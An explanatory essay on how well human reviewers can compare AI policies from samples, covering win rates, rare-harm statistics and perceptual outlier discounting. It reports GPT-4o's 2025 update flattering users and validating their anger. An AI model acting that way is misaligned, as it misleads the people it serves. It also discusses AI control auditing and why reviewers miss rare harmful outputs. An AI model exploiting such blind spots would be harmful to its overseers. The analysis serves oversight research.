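# Can human overseers reliably compare whole AI policies by inspecting samples of their behavior?

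## What does it mean to compare whole policies from samples?

In machine learning, a policy is the rule by which a system chooses what to do in each situation. For a language model, the situation is a prompt, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) defines the policy as a probability distribution over the texts the model might write in reply. Someone who sends the same prompt twice may get one good answer and one bad one. The policy includes both answers and their probabilities, and it covers every possible prompt. For systems that act on a computer, such as by running commands or sending messages, the policy is how likely the system is to take each action in each situation.

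Nobody can read a policy in that sense, so a developer choosing which of two versions of an assistant to release can look only at a sample, a limited set of outputs from each. A reviewer inspects such outputs, or records of actions, to judge them. Reviewers can mark each output separately. They can also read the whole batch and give one verdict on it, for example that the newer version is more careful. This kind of verdict is a set-level judgment.

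Scoring outputs separately does not by itself settle which set of outputs is better. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, distinguish preferences over responses to a given prompt from preferences over models. Anyone who can rank whole models can also rank responses, by comparing two models that differ on a single prompt. Ranking models from preferences over responses takes more information, because someone has to decide how many slightly worse answers to other prompts would cancel out one much better answer.

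### How single comparisons become a verdict on a policy

Much of the human feedback that shapes AI systems consists of comparisons between single outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a widely used training method, a developer starts with a model that can follow instructions. People read competing answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer uses these choices to train a reward model, a second network that scores any answer. The first model, called the policy, then generates new answers, and an algorithm shifts it towards those that the reward model scores highly.

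People who compare answers often rate how much better the preferred one is, on a five- or eight-point scale. According to Lambert, developers most commonly discard this rating before training and keep only which answer was preferred. Meta used the ratings when training Llama 2 but dropped them for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements.

Comparisons of the same kind help developers choose between finished models. On Arena, a public website, visitors read answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site uses these votes to rank the models with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. The method gives each AI model a rating, and the gap between two ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. Developers also enter unreleased versions under codenames, so that votes can influence "which models move forward."

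Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, define what such votes measure at the level of policies. Write P(y ≻ y′ | x) for the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers answer y to answer y′ on prompt x. The preference for policy π over policy π′ is then

P(π ≻ π′) = E[ P(y ≻ y′ | x) ],

an average in which x is a random prompt, y a random answer to it from π, and y′ a random answer from π′. Policy π wins if the result is at least one half. The common name for this quantity is the win rate. It does cover the whole of both policies, since every output enters in proportion to its probability, but all that enters is who won.

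### Policies A and B

Suppose two AI assistants, policy A and policy B, have mean quality of 8.0 and 7.7 points, where mean quality is a reviewer's average rating of ordinary outputs, excluding rare disasters. The ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 for both policies, so they overlap almost completely. Policy A also does serious harm once in 1,000 outputs, and policy B once in 100,000. Each harmful output counts as a loss of 10,000 points on the same scale.

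A reviewer could compare policies from samples by their mean quality, their rates of rare harmful behavior, or their most striking outputs. On mean quality, A looks better by 0.3. On rare harmful behavior, B is better by a factor of 100, but detecting this takes a very large sample. If the reviewer mainly remembers the most striking outputs, the result depends on the spread of the ratings and on luck. In 100 outputs from each policy, which will usually contain no serious harm, the worst answer would rate about 4.2 on average for A and about 3.9 for B, which slightly favors A. If B were more consistent, with a standard deviation of 1.0, its worst answer would rate about 5.2 and this comparison would favor B, even though the means and rates of harm were unchanged.

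A policy's expected value is the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probability. With a penalty of 10,000 points for each harmful output, A's expected value is 8.0 − 10,000/1,000 = −2.0, and B's is 7.7 − 10,000/100,000 = 7.6. B ranks higher for any penalty above about 300 points.

If ratings follow a normal distribution, the difference between one rating from A and one from B has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or about 2.12, so A wins about 55.6% of comparisons between ordinary outputs. Once in 1,000 draws, A produces something harmful and loses a comparison it would otherwise have had a slightly better than even chance of winning. This lowers its win rate by about 0.06 of a percentage point, which still leaves it at about 56%. Raising the penalty for a harmful output to a million points would not change the win rate, because every loss counts the same.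 Removing every harmful output from A would increase its win rate by as much as raising its mean quality by 0.003 of a point.

| Summary | Policy A | Policy B | Favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean quality | 8.0 | 7.7 | A |
| Win rate against the other policy | about 56% | about 44% | A |
| Harmful outputs per million | 1,000 | 10 | B |
| Expected value | −2.0 | 7.6 | B |
| Average of the worst 5% of outputs | about −195 | about 2.6 | B |
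| Worst possible output | serious harm | serious harm | neither |

The numbers for A and B are invented, but counting wins ignores severity whatever the numbers are. Whitfill and Slocum give an example with three prompts. One model wins two of them on small matters worth 0.2 points each, and the other wins the third by correcting a critical medical error, worth 100 points, so counting wins selects the wrong model. They also prove that no algorithm given only better-or-worse comparisons, however many, can always pick the most preferred model. The same record of wins is compatible with different preferences over the models, and the algorithm cannot determine from the record which preferences are the real ones.

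How often people prefer one answer to another doesn't always show how much better it is. Whitfill and Slocum consider two pairs of answers. In the first, the answers are identical except that one has an obvious spelling error. In the second, one answer gives dangerous medical advice and the other is accurate. Nearly everybody picks the better answer in both cases. Because the Bradley-Terry model assumes that larger improvements attract more votes, it assigns both improvements about the same importance.

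Zhang and Ranganath (2025) defend win rates in *Preference learning made easy*. They require that an evaluation rise with the probability that people prefer the model's output, and that it weight every case by how often the case occurs. They prove that only a win rate satisfies both requirements, or a variant that first passes each preference probability through some increasing function. An average of rewards qualifies only where the Bradley-Terry assumption holds. This result complements Whitfill and Slocum's more than it contradicts it. It establishes what comparisons can support without further assumptions, which is not enough to compare policies like A and B. Evaluators who care about severity have to collect something besides wins. Whitfill and Slocum, for example, asked people how much they would pay for the better answer.

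Disagreement among users makes matters worse. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study a population whose tastes differ and in which each person makes a single comparison. For every selection method, there are cases where the best policy would give about 2.5 times the average satisfaction of the selected one. This is true even if a user who finds one answer perfect and the other worthless picks correctly more than 99% of the time, and collecting more comparisons does not help. They apply this result to leaderboards such as Arena, which pool votes from people with very different uses in mind. Policies A and B are a simpler problem, since the win rate goes wrong there even with a single reviewer whose values are settled.

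### Which summary ought a reviewer to track?

The case for comparing policies by expected value is that a deployed policy acts millions of times, so its expected value will be very close to the average result per output for its users and everyone else. Using expected value also forces the reviewer to decide how much weight to give harm. The usual objection is that good outputs can offset bad ones in an average. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, point out that when developers constrain only a model's expected harmfulness, very safe responses can offset harmful ones, and the model still produces rare, severe outputs.

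A worst-case rule blocks that trade by ranking policies on the worst thing each might do. It is most attractive for harms that nobody can undo. For such harms, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, want to know the probability that a deployment produces at least one bad output, since for some risks "even a single failure can be catastrophic." They also note that evaluation sets hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Over 10,000 outputs, A is almost certain to do serious harm at least once, and B has about a 10% chance of doing so. Over a million outputs, both are almost certain to do it. If one such event would be ruinous, neither policy should be released. If it would be very bad but not ruinous, the worst-case rule is a poor guide, because it ignores the fact that B causes a hundredth as much harm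 as A.

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a term from economics and engineering, is the average of the worst share α of a policy's outcomes, such as the worst few percent. At α = 1 it equals the expected value. As α shrinks towards zero it approaches the worst case, and *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) makes this connection in its survey of training methods. Choosing α is difficult. Liu and colleagues recommend small values for medical or legal advice and larger ones for casual conversation and creative writing, where too much caution makes a model less helpful and less varied. They doubt that any one level suits every use.

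B scores far better than A on both expected value and the average of the worst 5% (CVaR), so the choice between these measures hardly matters here. It would matter if the harm were milder. If each harmful output lost between about 10 and about 300 points, A would score better on expected value and B on CVaR, and reasonable people could side with either. For harms as grave as the one in the example, expected value seems the best measure, because it is the simplest and already counts disasters at their full severity. But to use either measure, a reviewer needs some estimate of how often the harm occurs and how bad it is, and mean quality and win rate provide neither estimate.

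### Why the question is live

Developers already face choices in which tallies and overall impressions disagree. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one such choice, over whether to release an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update generally did well in standard evaluations and in A/B tests, which give a new version to a small number of users and compare their reactions with those of everyone else. But some expert testers, who had spent time with the model to form an overall impression, reported that its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI went with the users' reactions and released the update, then found that it flattered people and validated their doubts and anger, and began to withdraw it within days. The company has since committed to blocking releases on such qualitative signals even when the metrics look good. Because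 this sycophancy was common in the model's answers, the episode doesn't show whether people would notice a one-in-a-thousand harm. It does show that testers judging the model as a whole noticed a problem that the combined reactions to single answers had missed.

Rare harm is a harder case, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that researches the risks of advanced AI, has put it on its research agenda. In *Cognitive Science*, AISI discusses the problem in the context of AI control, a set of methods for limiting the damage that an untrustworthy AI system could do, in which automated filters flag suspicious actions and people decide what to do about them. AISI expects that a human auditor might by default see a stream of data that is "nearly all fine," which makes it hard to stay attentive enough to catch the exceptions. It asks for research that measures the resulting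 biases and finds ways to reduce them. A reviewer choosing between A and B has this problem with both policies, because nearly all of their outputs are fine and the difference that matters is how often the exceptions occur.

*AI alignment is a human problem*, a 2026 paper from the institute by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, argues that aligning AI with human wishes is largely a problem about people, and names five bottlenecks in human supervision. People's judgments are biased and shift with the context, and their values differ and conflict. They can attend to and get through only a limited amount of material. They are also limited in counterfactual reasoning (working out what would happen in other circumstances), and they cannot reliably check work beyond their own expertise. Each of these bottlenecks could spoil the comparison of A with B. Limited throughput keeps the sample small,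 and limited attention means a reviewer may miss a harmful output in it. A reviewer without the right expertise may read that output closely and still think it is good. A biased reviewer may give it too much weight or too little, and people with different values will not agree that it deserves a penalty of 10,000 points. Most of what a policy would do lies outside any sample, so the reviewer has to imagine it, which takes counterfactual reasoning.

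How badly each of these affects real reviewers is an empirical question. Most of the relevant experiments come from psychology and had people judge faces, gambles or luggage scans. In their workshop proposal *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues ask what human feedback signals measure, and note that researchers have rarely applied the long literature on biases in judgment to how people evaluate open-ended text.

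## How many samples would an error-free reviewer need?

Part of the difficulty of comparing policies comes from sampling itself. Even a reviewer who recognized every harmful output, weighed each one correctly and never got tired would miss any harm that didn't appear in the sample. A real reviewer needs at least as many outputs as this ideal one.

We assume for now that the outputs come from the same mix of situations as real use and are independent, so one harmful output doesn't change the chance that the next is harmful.

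### The chance of seeing any harm

If a share p of a policy's outputs is harmful, each output is harmless with probability 1 − p, and n independent outputs are all harmless with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. So the chance of seeing at least one harmful output is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose policy A does serious harm once in 1,000 outputs. A reviewer who reads 50 of its outputs has a 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95%, chance of seeing no harmful ones. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the reviewer needs to read n = ln(0.05)/ln(0.999), or about 3,000 outputs, which takes 50 hours at a minute each. For policy B, which does harm once in 100,000 outputs, the reviewer would need about 300,000. A reviewer who overlooked half of the harmful outputs would need roughly twice as many in each case.

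Medical researchers plan trials with this arithmetic. In *Reactogenicity of an Inactivated, Split-Virion Quadrivalent Influenza Vaccine in Infants and Children*, for example, a group of 600 gives a 95.1% chance of observing at least one case of a side effect that affects 1 person in 200. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same calculation to eight published sets of prompts for testing AI systems. Seven are large enough to catch harm that occurs in 1% of outputs, but none is large enough for A's rate of 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a model would have a 59% chance of giving no harmful answers to the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely cited set. With the largest set, which has 2,100 prompts, the chance would be 12%.

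### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose the reviewer has read n outputs and found no harm. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result is the one at which a clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand popularized it in medicine in 1983 with *If nothing goes wrong, is everything alright?*. Drug regulators use it to set an upper limit on the possible rate of side effects that no trial participant had, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had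 lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. Depending on the series, the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100.

For policies A and B the numbers are as follows.

| Outputs read | Chance that A shows no harm | Chance that B shows no harm | 95% upper bound if all are harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 99.95% | 1 in 17 |
| 500 | 61% | 99.5% | 1 in 170 |
| 3,000 | 5% | 97% | 1 in 1,000 |
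| 30,000 | practically 0 | 74% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 300,000 | practically 0 | 5% | 1 in 100,000 |

After 50 clean outputs, the reviewer can rule out only rates above about 6%, which is about 60 times A's actual rate. To show that a policy does harm less than once in 10,000 outputs, the reviewer needs about 30,000 outputs, all of them harmless. A policy that meets this standard can still fail the test. B's rate is a tenth of the threshold, yet B would produce at least one harmful output among the 30,000 about a quarter of the time. If the test allows one harmful output, the reviewer needs about 47,000 outputs for the same bound, and B would pass 92% of the time.

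The lower end of the range doesn't help either, because a sample with no harm in it is always compatible with a policy that never does harm. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the exact statistical interval for a rare harm often starts at zero, and that raising the lower end above zero can take an extremely large sample.

Using 3/n as a cautious guess at the harm rate can produce the wrong ranking. Suppose the reviewer has read 50 clean outputs from B and 5,000 from A. The upper bounds are 6% for B and 0.06% for A. With a penalty of 10,000 points per harmful output, these rates give expected penalties of 600 points per output for B and 6 for A. A now looks far safer, only because the reviewer read more of its outputs. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that conservative bounds can mislead in this way when analysts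 use them to make decisions, and recommends starting from whatever else is known about the risk. If an earlier version of A did harm once in 1,000 outputs and nobody has tried to fix it, 50 clean outputs should barely change the reviewer's estimate. This advice seems right, but it depends on prior information, and there may be very little of that for a new kind of model. People with different starting beliefs will also still disagree after a small clean sample.

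### Comparing two rates

Finding one harmful output shows that a policy can do harm, but not that it does more harm than another policy. Suppose policy A does harm once in 1,000 outputs and policy B once in 2,000, and the reviewer reads 3,000 outputs from each. On average, the reviewer will see 3 harmful outputs from A and 1.5 from B. But these counts vary so much that about a third of the time the reviewer will see at least as many from B, the safer policy, as from A.

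The usual standard for such a comparison has two parts. If the two rates are in fact equal, the test should report a difference, in either direction, no more than 5% of the time (a two-sided 5% test). If they differ by the stated amount, it should detect this 80% of the time (80% power). *Statistical primer*, a guide to sample-size calculations, gives the formula for the number of observations per group:

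n = [ z₁ √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z₂ √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ]² / (p₁ − p₂)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, p̄ is their average, z₁ = 1.960 for a two-sided 5% test, and z₂ = 0.842 for 80% power. With rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, n is about 47,000 outputs per policy. At a minute per output, one person working full time would need about nine months to read both samples.

The sample would contain about 47 harmful outputs from A and 24 from its rival. The gap of roughly 23 is 2.8 times its standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation), and 2.8 is the sum of the two z-values. The reviewer needs about 70 harmful outputs in this case, and the rarer they are, the more outputs the reviewer must inspect to find them. Kaur calculates that telling a rate of 1% from 0.5% takes 4,670 prompts per model, a tenth as many, because harm is ten times as common. None of the eight test sets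 is that large. The chance of detecting such a halving with them is between 15% and 59%, even though most are large enough to show that a model's rate is below 1%.

Policies A and B differ by a factor of 100, so they are much easier to tell apart. The formula gives about 8,100 outputs per policy. An exact calculation, which is more reliable when there are so few harmful outputs, gives nearly the same number. Real choices between two versions of one model are probably closer to the harder case, since a new version is rarely a hundred times safer than the old one.

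Clean and harmful samples also differ greatly in how strong they are as evidence. Suppose the reviewer knows the harm rates of A and B, but not which policy is which, and reads 50 outputs from one of them. If all are harmless, the probability that this policy is A drops from 50% to about 49%. If exactly one is harmful, the odds become about 95 to 1 that it is A. A clean result is stronger evidence when the harm is more common. Kaur compares a given harm rate with half that rate, using 520 prompts, and finds that a clean result is stronger evidence than a single harmful output when the higher rate is above about 1 in 750, and weaker evidence below that.

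### Why average quality is easier to judge

Comparing mean quality takes far fewer outputs. A's ordinary outputs rate 8.0 on average and B's 7.7, both with a standard deviation of 1.5. With 50 outputs from each, the difference between the two sample averages has a standard error of 1.5 × √(2/50) = 0.3, the same size as the true gap. A's sample average will therefore be higher than B's about 84% of the time. To meet the stricter standard above, the reviewer needs about 393 outputs per policy. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives this figure for any difference of 0.2 standard deviations.

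The same reasoning explains why comparing the rates of rare events takes so many samples. Suppose each output scores 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it isn't. When harm occurs about once in 1,000 outputs, these scores have a standard deviation of around 0.03. The gap between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 is 0.0005, or 0.018 standard deviations, which is about a tenth of the gap in mean quality measured the same way. The required sample grows with the inverse square of the gap, so it is roughly 120 times as large.

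Giving both policies the same prompts can reduce the number of samples needed to compare their mean quality. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analyzing the difference in scores on each question, because two models tend to score low on the same questions. By his formula, this halves the variance of the difference if the two models' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5. Using the same prompts helps little in comparing rates of rare harm unless both policies tend to fail on the same ones.

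This difference in difficulty can lead even the error-free reviewer to choose the wrong policy. Suppose the reviewer reads 50 outputs from A and 50 from B, subtracts the full 10,000 points for any harmful output, and picks the policy with the higher average. About 95% of the time, A's sample contains no harmful output, and A then usually wins on ordinary quality. The reviewer therefore picks A about 80% of the time, although A's expected value is −2.0 and B's is 7.6. With 100 outputs from each, the reviewer picks A slightly more often, 83% of the time, because the extra outputs do more to reveal A's small lead in quality than its harm. The chance of picking A doesn't fall to one half until about 700 outputs per policy, and it is about 5% at 3,000.

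### Why most small samples look too safe

If 1,000 error-free reviewers each read 50 outputs from A, about 951 of them will see no harm, about 48 will see one harmful output and perhaps one will see two. A reviewer who saw none would estimate the harm rate at zero, and one who saw a single case would estimate it at 2%, twenty times the true rate of 0.1%. The average of all their estimates matches the true rate, but no individual estimate is close to it.

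The number of harmful outputs in a sample follows a binomial distribution, whose lopsidedness, or skewness, is

(1 − 2p) / √(np(1 − p)).

A symmetrical distribution has a skewness of zero. For A, the skewness is about 4.5 with 50 outputs and 0.6 with 3,000. A large positive value means that most samples contain slightly less harm than the true rate implies and a few contain much more. In *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig use this formula to explain what happens when people learn about gambles by drawing sample outcomes. Across 40,246 trials, the typical participant saw unlikely outcomes less often than their true probabilities implied.

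Most reviewers who each read fewer than about 690 outputs from A would underestimate the rate of harmful outputs, and samples that people read by hand will often be smaller than that. Wulff and colleagues write that the majority will see too few rare outcomes in any finite sample, which is slightly too strong. Among reviewers who each read 800 outputs from A, 55% would see at least one harmful output and so would overestimate the rate.

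Asking more reviewers for their verdicts doesn't remove the skew if each reads a separate small sample. If five people read 50 different outputs each, there is a 22% chance that at least one of them sees A do serious harm, but only about a 0.1% chance that three or more do. A majority vote would therefore almost always discard a report of serious harm, whereas pooling the 250 outputs would keep it.

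### When outputs are not independent

Failures often cluster. Jones and colleagues measure a query's elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to it shows a given behavior, and find that much of the risk often comes from the few queries where this chance is highest. Suppose A fails half the time on one prompt in 500 and never on any other. Its overall failure rate is still 1 in 1,000. A reviewer who reads one answer to each of 50 prompts drawn at random from real use still has a 95% chance of seeing no failures, so clustering alone does not change the calculation.

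A reviewer needs more outputs when several of them answer the same prompt. If the reviewer reads ten answers to each of five prompts, there is only about a 1% chance that one of the prompts is of the dangerous kind. When one is, about five harmful answers tend to appear together. A 95% chance of seeing any harm takes about 1,500 prompts with ten answers each, or 15,000 outputs, compared with 3,000 when each output answers a different prompt.

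Survey statisticians express this loss as a design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of outputs per cluster and ρ is the correlation between outputs in the same cluster. Dividing the number of outputs by the design effect gives the approximate number of independent outputs that would carry the same information. In the example, ρ is about 0.5 and the design effect is 5.5. Kaur notes that even with a correlation of 0.1, a sample made up of clusters of 25 carries only as much information as an independent sample 29% of its size.

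Ordinary evaluations have this problem too. On a reading test that asks several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the naive one, so the test was only as precise as one with about a ninth as many independent questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. A sample of 1,000 outputs would then be only as precise as 160 to 360 independent ones. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that corrects for this by computing clustered standard errors, and that also computes the sample size needed to compare two models.

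Published results sometimes leave the unit of counting unclear. Kaur discusses the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, which reported harmful answers to 4 of 328 prompts. The testers sampled five answers per prompt, or 1,640 in all, but the card did not state how many of these were harmful. Readers can estimate the share of prompts that led to a harmful answer, but not the share of answers that were harmful, which is closer to what users would experience.

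The choice of unit can change which policy looks safer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When each model answered once, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. A Llama model looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B in small samples, but the order reversed after 1,000 answers per request. One answer per request mainly measures how often a model does harm overall, while thousands of answers per request show how many requests can ever produce harm. Ranking policies by expected value requires the overall rate, weighted by how often users send each kind of request.

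Systems that take actions require similar care. If an agent sends 200 commands during one task, the commands depend on each other, and a reviewer who reads them all may have learned about little more than one situation. Kaur makes this point about experts who try to provoke a model into misbehaving. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each adapted to the previous reply, has run one trial and must start over to run a second.

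The assumption that the sample comes from real use is even harder to do without. Kaur shows that a clean result on one set of prompts places no upper limit on harm in deployment unless there is reason to think the prompts resemble what users will send. If A fails only on requests in a language the testers never tried, the reviewer could read a million of its answers and find nothing wrong.

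## Do people perceive the average of a set, and what happens to the odd item?

A reviewer who gives one verdict on fifty outputs has to combine them into a single impression. Vision researchers study a form of this ability called ensemble perception, in which people perceive summary statistics of a group of similar items, such as their average, at a glance. Most experiments use spots, lines or faces. They measure how accurate the perceived average is and how much an unusual item contributes to it, both of which matter for comparing policies.

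### Knowing the average without knowing the items

Ariely (2001), in *Seeing Sets*, showed two students sets of 4, 8, 12 or 16 spots for half a second. Each set had equal numbers of spots in four sizes. In one task, a test spot then appeared and the students judged whether it was larger or smaller than the average size in the set. In another, they judged whether a spot of that size had been in the set.

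The students judged the average size accurately. Their typical error was 4 to 6% of the spot's size when the sizes in the set were similar and 6 to 12% when they varied widely, and it did not grow with the number of spots. Yet they could hardly tell which sizes had been in the set, even when it had only four spots. The sizes were different enough to tell apart, since absent ones differed from present ones by at least 18%, about three times the difference people could detect in a simpler comparison. The students did know something about the range, and mostly rejected spots smaller or larger than any in the set.

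This result is partly arithmetic, because averaging cancels random errors and someone who sees each spot imprecisely can still know the average. To check how much this explains, Ariely simulated an observer who misjudges each spot but averages perfectly. Errors of 12% per spot reproduced the students' results on the average, but reproducing their results on membership required errors of 40%, so canceling errors cannot be the whole explanation.

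Two observers is a very small sample, but later experiments support the finding. *Global and local interference effects in ensemble encoding* (Sama, Srikanthan and colleagues, 2021) describes six experiments with 24 to 29 people each. Most of the experiments used eight triangles pointing in different directions. Participants could not distinguish the directions they had seen from others in the same range that had not been shown. In *Perceptual averaging on relevant and irrelevant featural dimensions*, people who saw a set of bars were more likely to say they had seen the average tilt than a tilt that was actually in the set.

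Reviewers would probably remember individual transcripts better than people remember individual spots, even though, if reading worked the same way, they could have an accurate sense of a policy's mean quality and be unable to say what was in the batch. Ariely expected people to retain more about an item that catches their eye or fits a category they already have, such as a familiar face in a crowd. A slightly larger spot fits no such category, but many events in transcripts do, so a reviewer can remember that an assistant deleted a file or recommended the wrong dose.

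### What people can average

Whitney and Yamanashi Leib (2018), in *Ensemble Perception*, review evidence that people can judge the average direction of moving dots, the average hue or tilt of a group of objects, and the average emotion or gaze of a crowd of faces. In one experiment, four faces in a group changed expression between two displays. Participants could not locate any of the four, but they could tell better than chance which display had the happier faces on average. People can also judge how much expressions vary in a crowd of up to 16 faces after seeing it for one second.

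People can also average items that appear one after another. They can estimate the average expression of a sequence of faces even at 20 faces per second, too fast to register each one. They can do the same for sizes, positions or musical tones, and they seem to combine at least as many items in a sequence as when they see the whole set at once. But the first or last item can bias the estimate.

Quality is more abstract than size, so an experiment on lifelikeness is more relevant to AI outputs. Participants saw groups of animals, plants and household objects, in some cases for only a quarter of a second, and rated how lifelike each group was on average. Their ratings closely followed the mean of other people's ratings of the individual objects. Iakovlev and Utochkin (2023), in *Ensemble averaging*, add economic value to the properties that people can average and describe a model of how people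 rapidly average written numbers.

An overseer comparing two policies has to form an average for each. According to Whitney and Yamanashi Leib, people can extract averages from up to four groups at once, though they do better when they can give one group their full attention.

### How outliers lose influence

An average should count every item equally, but people often give unusual items less weight than the others. Epstein, Quilty-Dunn and colleagues (2020), in *The Outlier Paradox*, measured this outlier discounting with tilted lines. They showed 26 students twelve lines for a fifth of a second and asked them to set an adjustable line to the average tilt of all twelve. On half the trials, ten lines were within about 22 degrees of one another, and the other two were about 72 degrees from the average of those ten. These two outliers shift the arithmetic average by 12 degrees.

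The students' answers clustered more tightly around the average of the ten ordinary lines than around the average of all twelve. The effect size (Cohen's d) was 0.78, where 0.8 is conventionally large, and 1.89 in a second experiment with 16 students. The students were asked for the average of all the lines, so discounting the outliers was a systematic error. The discounting was incomplete, because answers still leaned somewhat towards the outliers and were less precise than for sets without them (d = 1.81).

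Sets with outliers also cover a wider range, which by itself makes averaging harder. To separate the two effects, Epstein and colleagues included sets with the same range but evenly spread lines. People made larger errors on these than on the sets with outliers, as would be expected if they partly discounted the outliers and averaged a narrower group.

The paradox in the title is that an item is an outlier only relative to the average, so the visual system seems to need the average before it can exclude outliers from it. The paper proposes that the visual system solves this by averaging repeatedly. The first rough average includes every line. Lines far from it then count for less, which moves the average towards the majority and makes the outliers clearer on the next pass. To test this, the experimenters covered the lines with a pattern after 50, 100, 200, 300 or 500 milliseconds. Answers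 were biased towards the outliers at every duration up to 300 milliseconds, but the bias shrank as viewing time increased and was no longer detectable at 500 milliseconds.

Iakovlev and Utochkin propose a mechanism that discounts outliers without repeated passes. Each line strongly activates neurons tuned to its tilt and more weakly activates those tuned to similar tilts. The brain adds up this activity and takes the tilt at the peak as the average. Similar lines activate overlapping groups of neurons, so their activity combines into a tall peak. An outlier adds activity elsewhere, which hardly moves the peak.

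They tested this account with skewed sets, in which most items lie near one end of the range and a tail extends towards the other. Participants saw 24 triangles for half a second and reported their average direction. Their answers shifted slightly from the true average towards the most common direction. The shift was 9% of the gap between the two among twelve experienced observers and 5% among 49 people tested online. In the most skewed sets, where the gap was 20 degrees, that is only one or two degrees. People therefore seem to average sets with a long tail almost correctly, but to discount items much more when they stand clearly apart from the rest.

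Reviewers usually read outputs one after another, so discounting in sequences matters more to them than discounting in sets shown all at once. Zhang and Emmanouil (2025), in *Outlier Discounting in Temporal Ensembles*, showed people twelve lines, two of them outliers, either all at once or in sequence. People discounted the outliers about equally in both formats, but outliers late in the sequence kept more of their weight. A longer delay before the answer didn't change this, but adding ordinary lines after the late outliers brought the discounting back. People seem to use later items to confirm that an earlier one was unusual. If this holds for transcripts, a bad output followed by thirty good ones would count for less than the same output at the end of the batch.

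### Why giving extremes less weight can improve decisions

Other experiments estimate how much each item in a set, including the moderately unusual ones, influences people's judgment of the average. Li, Herce Castañón and colleagues (2017), in *Robust averaging protects decisions from noise in neural computations*, had 24 people judge whether the average tilt of eight striped patches was clockwise or counterclockwise from the tilt of a central patch. Each person made 2,048 judgments. Degree for degree, patches with tilts close to the central patch's influenced the answers more than patches with extreme tilts, a pattern called robust averaging.

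The researchers describe it with a simple formula. If Xᵢ is the tilt of patch i relative to the center, the evidence for one answer over the other is

DV = Σ sign(Xᵢ) · |Xᵢ|ᵏ.

With k = 1, every degree counts equally and the formula gives an ordinary sum. Participants' choices fitted values of k below 1, so each extra degree of tilt counted for less than the one before. With k = 0.5, for example, a patch tilted by 40 degrees counts only twice as much as one tilted by 10 degrees, although it is tilted four times as far.

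Compression discards information, yet the participants who compressed more also made more correct judgments. To explain this, Li and colleagues propose that the brain makes random errors while combining the items. If the brain's total sensitivity is limited, these errors do less damage when it responds most strongly to differences among items near the decision boundary. But Li and colleagues assume that the goal is to get the direction of the average right. For a reviewer comparing A and B, nearly all the difference in expected value comes from very rare, extremely bad outputs, so compressing the extremes removes the information that matters most.

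Robust averaging also appears with faces. In *Robust averaging of emotional faces and its association with psychotic-like experiences*, Gibbs, Dong and colleagues (2026) showed 206 students eight faces for two seconds and asked whether the faces were more positive or more negative on average. The four faces in the middle of each group's emotional range had an average weight of 0.44 in the decision, and the four at the extremes had 0.20 (d = 0.70). The difference appeared only when the expressions varied widely. *How disconfirmatory evidence shapes confidence in decision-making* reports the same pattern for sets of eight colored items. However, Li and colleagues cite an experiment that failed to find the effect.

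### When unusual items count for more

People can still notice an item that they discount when judging the average. In *Comparing set summary statistics and outlier pop out in vision* (2018), observers saw two clouds of tilted bars. In one experiment, they judged which cloud had the more clockwise average tilt. In the other, the averages were equal and observers had to find an outlier in one of the clouds. Their success depended mainly on how far the outlier was from the edge of the cloud's range of tilts. An item far enough outside the range can "pop out," meaning that people notice it quickly.

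This doesn't happen with every kind of item. Epstein and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Haberman and Whitney in which people discounted two emotionally deviant faces in a set of twelve, although these faces did not pop out. People apparently did not do this deliberately.

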